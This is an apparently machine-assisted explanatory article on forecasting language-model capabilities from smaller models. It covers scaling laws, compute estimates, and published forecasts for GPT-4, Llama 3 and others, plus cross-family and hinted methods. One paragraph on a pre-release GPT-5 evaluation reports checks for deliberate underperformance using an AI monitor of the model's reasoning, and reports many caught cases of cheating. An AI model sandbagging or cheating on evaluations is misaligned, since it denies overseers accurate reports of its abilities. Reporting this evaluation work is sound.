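# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from smaller models, and what happens when the training paradigm changes

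## How models are trained, measured and extrapolated

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what an AI model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Forecasting is useful because a developer can usually afford a very large training run only once and has to choose the settings beforehand. It also matters for safety, because a new model might have abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems.

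Any warning about a model that does not exist yet has to come from existing models, which are smaller or older, and the forecaster has to assume that something carries over from them to the planned model. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI argued that having some sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Few dispute that, but researchers disagree about how far the forecasts hold, especially when developers change the way they build models.

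### Training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network in which the calculation at each point in a text can use all the text before it. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training begins with pretraining. According to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the parameters start at random values, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a sequence, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the real sequence more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

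Those other techniques make up post-training. The most important here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in both stages, using human ratings in the second. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after RL. When GPT-4 was released in 2023, RL mostly shaped how models responded to users, but developers have since used it much more heavily to improve reasoning and coding.

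Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a transformer there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the training-compute estimate 6ND, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, for a total of 6N per token. The estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out some smaller groups of operations, such as those that grow with the length of the text. For Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

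### Measurement

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, which is text kept out of its training data. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. Lower is better, so a model that raised its probability for every correct token from one quarter to one half would improve its loss from 1.39 to 0.69 in natural-log units. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as loss.

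A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Code, for example, is more predictable than conversation. Splitting the same text into different tokens also changes the average loss per token. Comparisons therefore need a fixed test set and must account for differences in tokenization. For GPT-4, OpenAI measured loss on code from its internal codebase, which was convenient, large and absent from the training data.

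Loss also doesn't directly measure what a model can do, so researchers test models on downstream tasks, usually collected into benchmarks. MMLU, an older and widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmark scores can change less smoothly than loss, and some show emergence, meaning that they stay near chance in small models and rise sharply in larger ones.

Single benchmarks also saturate as models approach full marks. A capability index addresses this by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. On the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Another measure is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Tasks are measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and the horizon is the task length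 at which a model succeeds half the time. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests, more narrowly, whether a model could do something that enables serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that assessed whether the model or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. The evaluators also had to check whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. They used another AI system to review its written reasoning, judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. The evaluation took place after training, when any dangerous capability would already exist, whereas a forecast is meant to give warning earlier.

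### The two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to training compute, model size or data. The simpler of the two standard ones uses compute alone:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

L(C) is the predicted pretraining loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes. A sets the size of the reducible part, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. The developer chooses C, but E, A and a have to be estimated from the losses of models already trained. Subtracting E from the loss and plotting the result against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, gives a straight line with slope −a. Extrapolating means extending that line to larger amounts of compute.

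Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, established laws of this kind for language models in 2020, though without the constant E. In their fits, the loss fell as a pure power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but they knew it had to end, since the loss must level off somewhere above zero. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added the constant in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They interpreted it as the entropy of the data, the real unpredictability in text and images that would leave even a perfect model with that much loss. The rest of the loss, the reducible part, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They could fit the constant for images and video, but not for language, because the loss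 of even the largest language models of the day was still too far above it.

The other standard law separates model size from data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E again stands for the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. (This A differs from the one in the compute law.) Researchers choose N and D and estimate E, A, B, α and β. For a given compute budget C, they can then look for the N and D that minimize the loss while satisfying 6ND = C. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, correcting Kaplan's advice to put most new compute into size.

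When N and D do follow that best path, the second law collapses into the first, with a = αβ/(α + β).

To check the estimates, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
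|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293.2) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used about 20, based on two other methods. The original fit's error bars were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

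With the refitted constants, a is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is much smaller, but it applies to the whole loss rather than only the part above E. An exponent is hard to interpret without the loss floor used in the same fit.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and it used about the same compute as Chinchilla. Under the refitted formula, Gopher's loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The training recipes also differed slightly in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from Chinchilla's better balance of size and data. Still, a small difference in loss accompanied a clear difference in ability. Neither scaling law contains a term for MMLU, so predicting ability from loss requires a further fitted relationship,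 which has its own errors.

No settled theory explains the scaling curves. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it a still-open question why loss should follow a power law at all. The laws have held where people have checked, and the case for extending them rests mostly on that record.

### Two kinds of forecast

A developer can forecast a large model's loss by training a series of smaller models with the same recipe, fitting a law to their losses and extrapolating to the large one. The recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the rule for scaling up. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, by fitting a compute law with an irreducible term to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This method controls for almost everything except scale, but outsiders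 can rarely use it because they have neither the recipe nor the small models.

Outsiders can look for trends across released models. Models of different sizes made with the same recipe form a model family, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that each family has its own fitted constants, so a prediction from one family is valid only for the way that family scales. Forecasting across families requires a common measure, which they built from benchmark scores.

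Researchers also plot a capability index or a time horizon against release dates, which doesn't require knowing how much compute anyone used. But a trend over time combines the effects of bigger budgets, better methods and whatever else the industry changed, so its slope can change when any of these changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on one fixed set of code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later progress.

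Forecasters can backtest either approach by withholding known results and checking whether the approach predicts them. A backtest can only cover the kinds of change that have already happened.

### Four sizes of change

How much a forecast can be trusted depends on what will differ between the models that supply the evidence and the model in question.

In the mildest case, the developer keeps the same training recipe and only uses more compute, which is the situation scaling laws describe. Even then, the trend line may curve. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend at their largest compute budgets and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size.

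A changed recipe alters the data, the optimiser or the balance between size and tokens, but keeps the architecture and the training stages the same. Some of these changes have little effect, as when Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and the loss barely changed. Changing the data can matter much more. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, for Gopher's compute budget, a law fitted on one collection of web text gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while curves fitted on another give 73 billion. Researchers often express the benefit of a better recipe as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

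The standard scaling laws have no term for a change in training method. Pretraining loss describes the model before RL begins, so two models with equal loss could end up with quite different abilities if developers then add a great deal of RL. Something like this may have happened with "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted heavier RL, reasoning tokens and more computation per answer. Those changes came within months of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

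A changed architecture replaces the design of the network itself, as when transformers replaced the recurrent networks used in earlier language models. The quantities in the formulas may then need redefining. For example, each token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through only some of the parameters, so 6ND overstates the compute if N counts all of them. Whether mixture-of-experts is a new architecture or a variant of the transformer is partly a matter of taste, and some other changes are also hard to classify as a changed architecture or a changed recipe.

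A training paradigm is the general architecture and training method used to build a model, currently a transformer trained to predict text and then trained with RL. "Paradigm continuity" means that both stay the same between the models a forecaster has measured and the model being forecast. More scale, new data and a better optimiser are still allowed. A developer usually knows whether its next model will meet this condition, but an outside forecaster looking two years ahead has to guess.

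## The case for predicting a large model from small runs of the same recipe

When a developer changes only the scale of a training run, small runs can be used to predict how the large one will perform. Any difference in performance comes from compute, apart from some variation due to the random starting values, and the developer can record a forecast before the large run finishes. Developers have published several such forecasts, some for models trained with at least a thousand times more compute than the small runs, and most were close. But companies have little reason to publish forecasts that missed, so the public record probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

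Developers also stake a lot of money on these curves. Meta trained small models to decide how large to make its 2024 flagship (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extrapolating from them gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. At larger budgets, the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its minimum, so a small error in size raises the loss only slightly.

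### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, was highly accurate. The company also tried to predict something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. Using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

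−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The mean is over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the small models. As compute C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to solving every problem on every attempt.

The logarithm makes the formula awkward for hard problems. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts weighs heavily in the average, and one it never solves makes the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that the small models solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four of the other five groups. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

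This forecast was made in advance and across a large gap. But it covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally, and anyone worried about new abilities will care most about problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a past bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

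Outsiders could not repeat the GPT-4 forecast because OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training compute secret. A more recent forecast is easier to check because Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, released its Delphi models along with their data, code and training settings. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast for its largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

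### From compute to task loss to accuracy

Developers usually forecast accuracy in two steps, predicting task loss from compute and then accuracy from task loss. Task loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. It tends to fall steadily even while small models still answer incorrectly, so forecasters can extrapolate it.

For Llama 3, Meta pretrained small models with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. It fitted a straight line relating training compute to task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve relating task loss to accuracy. To forecast the flagship model's accuracy, Meta used the first fit to predict its loss from the planned compute, then the second to predict accuracy from that loss. The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs,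 and the forecast only slightly underestimated its accuracy.

Two details weaken this evidence a little. First, the small runs didn't reach far enough up the sigmoid, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the second fit. Those models had different training data and a different tokenizer, so the forecast wasn't strictly based on one recipe. Second, ARC Challenge was an easy benchmark by then. The flagship scored 96.9% after post-training, and a sigmoid is almost flat that close to 100%, so a forecaster could be quite wrong about the loss and still be nearly right about the accuracy.

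Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested the two-step method on more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of small models to predict two larger ones, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. These targets had hundreds of training tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that minimize loss for a given budget. Compute alone wasn't enough to describe them, so the first step used model size N and training tokens D separately:

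task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(−k × (task loss − L₀)))

The first formula has the same form as Hoffmann's law for pretraining loss, with constants fitted separately for each task. In the second, b and a set the lower and upper limits of accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets its steepness (k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls).

Training the whole ladder of small models took about 1% of the compute used for the target models. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and these were often tasks with noisier scores. A developer could accept the smaller errors, but an error of 7 points might be larger than the difference between two models the developer is choosing between.

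The method can also rank options differently from the small runs it is based on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a fleet of open models, compares three candidate mixes of training data. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of sample requests paired with good answers, had the best average over 13 benchmarks. The mix with the most web text came last. The two-step forecast reversed that order for larger models, up to 31 billion parameters, and the developers adopted the web-heavy mix. The second step, from loss to accuracy, came from earlier models trained on other mixes, so the developers had to assume that the same loss means the same accuracy whatever the data. It is hard to know whether they chose well, because a direct test would require training the rejected mixes at full size too.

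### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, the same loss for both steps. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, and a developer's two small runs reach a loss of 2.7 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.2 at 10²² FLOP. The reducible part has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves it. Another hundredfold increase should halve it again, to 0.25, which gives a loss of 1.95 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

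The benchmark has four answer options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Suppose that the fitted link from loss L to accuracy is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(10 × (L − 2.1)))

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run | 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 25% |
| Larger small run | 10²² | 2.20 | 45% |
| Planned model, same recipe | 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 86% |
| Planned model, improved recipe | 10²⁴ | 1.85 | 94% |

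The two-step forecast is much higher than a straight-line forecast from the accuracies alone, because the planned model is past the steepest part of the sigmoid. A straight line from 25% through 45% would give 65%.

The forecast depends heavily on the shape of that sigmoid, though, and the two small runs don't determine it. Suppose models could never get a quarter of the questions right, because of faulty answer keys or for some other reason, so accuracy levelled off at 75%. A sigmoid with that ceiling can pass through the same two small-run scores, and it predicts about 70% for the planned model. To tell the two curves apart, the developer needs models that already score well, which is why Meta used Llama 2.

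In the last row of the table, the developer improves the recipe after making the forecast, and the loss comes out at 1.85. Accuracy is then 94% instead of 86%. Reaching that loss with the old recipe would have taken about 30 times as much compute, so the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of about 30 at this scale. Both steps of the original forecast still hold for the old recipe, but they don't apply to the model the developer trained.

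### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Two fits mean two sources of error, and a small mistake about loss can become a large one about accuracy where the sigmoid is steep. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted

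−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. For multiple-choice tasks, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. Their formula closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of each problem's pass rate, but Krajewski and colleagues took the logarithm of one overall score, so they didn't need a reliable pass rate for every problem.

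They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, with 20 training tokens per parameter, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step versions sometimes fitted the small runs better but predicted the larger runs less accurately.

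This doesn't settle which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a single-step fit and found it less robust than two steps. The direct law was extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with Meta's 3,800, so it has not been tested over a similar range. It also needs small models that already score clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than 5 points above chance from their fits, and found that extrapolation became reliable only once compute passed a threshold that varied by task.

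### Forecasting tasks that small models fail

A newer method tries to work below that threshold by giving the small models hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) turned each benchmark into a series of easier versions, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, or all of it with some of the words masked. With enough hints, even models that scored near zero unaided began to answer correctly, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints increased.

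More help turned out to act much like more compute. The researchers could therefore fit one law to both, in which accuracy is a sigmoid of

β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

with a fitted floor and ceiling. H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted constants. The small models supply data at many levels of H, which fixes the shape of the curve. To forecast a large model's unaided score, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

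They backtested this on Marin's Delphi models, whose unaided scores on GSM8K stay between about 0.5% and 2% for every model below 10²² FLOP. The largest, at 10²³ FLOP, scores 25.9%. In this test, a stronger teacher model that could see the solution helped by influencing each token the small model wrote. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, the hinted law predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP barely improved it.

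The ordinary method can also overestimate scores. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a competition maths test. The model actually scored 12%, but the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

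Hinting requires correct worked solutions and a teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. The Delphi result also depended on training several copies of each small model from different random starting values. With a single copy at each of the original budgets, the average error over nine fits rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Nobody has yet shown that hints work for dangerous-capability evaluations, and the researchers leave that test to future work. Still, this is the best evidence so far that forecasters can extrapolate even when small models score near zero.

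### Forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning

Scores on some tasks improve with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so perhaps no single formula fits them all. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on the histories of 144 open training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely scores later in a run from the model's benchmark scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text.

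On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which use a sigmoid to predict accuracy from loss. The logistic laws also had the advantage of using the true future loss. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were about right, with its 80% prediction intervals containing 77.6% of the actual scores.

Unlike the forecasts for GPT-4 or Llama 3, these numbers measure predictions within a single training run. NeuNeu uses the first 20% of the run to predict the remaining 80%. A developer could use it to stop a disappointing run early or to prepare for tests, but only after using a fifth of the run's compute. It cannot forecast a large model whose training has not begun.

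Hu and colleagues also report that NeuNeu generalises to model families and architectures absent from its training data. They tested it on Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B. The Pythia models test whether NeuNeu generalises to a new family, new data and new sizes. Only OLMo-Hybrid-7B tests a substantially different architecture, and it still has a transformer's attention layers, mixed with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text.

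NeuNeu also uses that model's own early scores. Hu and colleagues found that it kept about 90% of its advantage over the logistic laws when they removed the token probabilities and gave it only the past scores. This suggests that learning curves have similar shapes in a transformer and a hybrid, but it doesn't show whether small transformers could predict a large hybrid before its training starts. The logistic laws' errors were about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on new runs of the familiar recipes. A link between loss and accuracy fitted to one group of models therefore seems to transfer poorly to others, even when the forecaster knows the exact loss.

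### What the method holds fixed

The same formula may fit models trained on different data, but with new constants. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on C4, an older collection of web text, this was true for eight general tasks. On code and maths, the models stayed at chance because C4 contains too little of either. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of ways to choose training data, concludes that developers have to train the small models again if they add or remove a kind of data.

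Changing the tokenizer can substantially change the loss per token. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. A model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss per token about 24% higher with the newer tokenizer, because each token covers more text. Forecasters can correct for this by measuring loss per character or per byte.

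The small runs also use the same architecture as the large model. Krajewski and colleagues tested only standard transformers, not mixture-of-experts models, and warned that their exponents might depend on the recipe. The data-mixing survey recommends redoing the small runs when the architecture or the data changes.

The learning rate sets how much the optimiser adjusts the parameters at each step. The best value depends on the size of the model and the length of the run, so developers fix a rule for choosing the rate rather than the rate itself. Llama 3's peak rate was nearly four times as high for the model with 8 billion parameters as for the one with 405 billion. Marin's rule for Delphi includes a correction that halves the rate for every tenfold increase in training tokens. If the rule suits small models better than large ones, the large model's loss will be higher than predicted for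 reasons unrelated to scale. Tuning can matter as much for the smallest models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, though it advises care in extrapolating them.

The last things held fixed are the format of the test and the stage of training at which the developer gives it. Most of these forecasts concern models straight after pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs its own scaling laws. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. Their method failed when the model had to pick a lettered option instead, a format in which small models tend to score near chance. The number of attempts also matters. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts raised the HumanEval pass rate faster in models trained with more compute, so a forecast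 for one attempt can't simply be scaled up to thirty.

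## The case for predicting across model families

A forecast based on small runs of one training recipe has to be redone when the developer changes the recipe. Researchers who compare many model families argue that part of the forecast can still hold. In their view, recipes differ in how much ability they produce from a given amount of compute, but abilities correlate in much the same way across recipes. If so, a model's scores on easy tests would predict its score on a hard one, even if its recipe was new.

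Compute alone is a poor basis for comparing families. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Falcon-180B was trained with 4.5 times as much compute as Llama-2-70B, yet both scored about 70% on MMLU. Microsoft's Phi-2 was trained with about a quarter as much compute as the smallest Llama-2 model, yet it scored 58% and the Llama model scored 44%. Part of Phi-2's advantage probably came from training on text written by other models, and the estimate of its training compute leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

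### From easy tests to hard ones

Ruan and colleagues started with a table of scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models straight after pretraining) from 21 families. Some families were trained on ordinary web text, others largely on code or synthetic text. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, multilingual ability, school maths and programming. A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others, so much of the table is redundant.

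Principal component analysis takes advantage of this. It replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of those columns, the principal components. The weights are such that the first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Here the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the top three about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues could therefore describe each model with three numbers, its capability vector S, and they proposed three relationships:

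Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

logit(Y) ≈ β · S + α

Bᵢ is the model's score on easy benchmark i, and the weights γᵢ come from the principal component analysis. C is training compute. Y is accuracy on the harder task, and logit(Y) = log(Y/(1 − Y)) is the inverse of a sigmoid, so accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as capabilities increase. A dot means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding up the results. (Ruan and colleagues wrote the equations for error rates, which reverses some signs.)

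Only the equation for S has constants that depend on the family, f. θ_f sets how fast a family's capabilities rise with compute, and ν_f sets the level they start from. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. The method's key assumption is that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities they all share.

Within families, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line explained over 90% of the variation. No family had more than eight models, though, so this isn't a very demanding test. The fit was looser for the second and third components.

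Substituting the second equation into the third gives an ordinary compute law for one family, in which logit(Y) is linear in log C. Ruan and colleagues used this to put all the models on a common scale, by calculating how much compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to match each model's predicted performance. The ratio of that compute to the compute the model actually used is much like a compute-equivalent gain, measured between whole families.

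### How the predictions did

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the third equation to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and checked it on the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so for those the team cut the compute limit to a quarter. The capability scores predicted where larger models would begin to succeed, even when the smaller models were barely above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The method did less well on another task, transliterating words into a phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

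They also predicted how models would perform as agents on multi-step tasks. They used models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, including proprietary ones whose training compute was secret. They withheld the best tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and fitted the equation to the rest. It closely predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, although the models in the fit scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, had a large weight in both predictions. The result is impressive for so little data, but a test on so few models could easily have gone well by luck.

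Ruan and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using models that didn't exist when they published their fitted formulas in May 2024. By September they had collected 20 such models from 8 families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four emergent tasks were accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the predictions were reasonable for models that wrote out their reasoning. They were somewhat off for models that answered directly, but still better than predictions from compute.

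One of the new families was Jamba, a hybrid of transformer and recurrent layers, so the test did include a changed architecture. But a single hybrid family is little evidence about architectures in general, and the formula used Jamba's own benchmark scores as input.

That last point applies to all these results. The third equation predicts a hard score from easy scores, so the model must already have been trained and given the easy tests. The GPT-4 result therefore differs in kind from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. It would have helped an evaluator decide whether an expensive test was worth running on a new model, but nobody could have used it as a warning before training.

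### Using the method after a change of recipe

A developer can use the equations to forecast how a model with a new recipe will perform before training it. The developer trains a few small models with that recipe, gives them the easy tests and estimates θ_f and ν_f. The developer then extrapolates S to the planned compute and puts the result into the third equation, fitted to everyone else's models, to predict performance on the hard task. The small models don't need to do well on the hard task, because the link between the easy tests and the hard task comes from other families. A few models can be enough to estimate that link. On GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues got similar results from a well-chosen set of 12 models as from all 47.

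This is the strongest reason to think that forecasts can stay accurate when the training recipe changes. Predicting from benchmark scores rather than loss also helps, because every model family is scored on the same test and differences in tokenizer no longer matter.

Developers still need to do small training runs with the new recipe. Ruan and colleagues found that writing out reasoning began to help Phi and DeepSeek-Coder, a family trained on code, at lower compute than other families, but that the benefit then grew more slowly as compute increased. So a developer can't assume that a new family will improve at the same rate as an old one. The method also assumes that all the models in a family are equally efficient and that no benchmark answers leaked into the training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ignoring systematic differences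 between families can make predictions less accurate.

The more serious risk is that a new recipe changes the link between scores on easy tests and performance on harder tasks. If a training method made models much better at long tasks but barely affected their scores on short questions, the easy tests would miss most of the improvement. Ruan and colleagues had tried only light prompting and simple agent software, and they left fine-tuning and heavier computation per answer to later work. Developers went on to change those parts of the recipe most.

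### Filling in a table of scores

Another approach borrows from film recommendation systems, which guess how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, treated models as the viewers and tasks as the films. They gathered scores for 72 models on 29 tasks from papers, leaderboards and developers' documentation, which filled 56% of the table. To estimate the missing scores, they gave each model i a list of numbers pᵢ and each task j a list qⱼ, chosen so that

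scoreᵢⱼ ≈ pᵢ · qⱼ

fitted the known scores as closely as possible. This matrix factorisation requires no knowledge of training compute. Its average error on withheld scores was about 9.5 points out of 100. A small neural network that also received facts about the models and tasks, such as model family and size, cut this to 7.9.

Those errors are large compared with those of the best forecasts from small runs. Some of the error may come from the data, since publications often report scores up to 10 points apart for the same model and task. In a test on larger models, such as Llama-2-70B, the method had a larger squared error than an ordinary scaling law when given no scores for the target model. It did better than the scaling law when given the target's scores on just two tasks, so it too works best when the model already exists.

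### Forecasting from release dates

A forecaster looking a year or two ahead has no easy scores to use and usually doesn't know which training recipes developers will choose. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, dealt with this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) by using the release date as the input.

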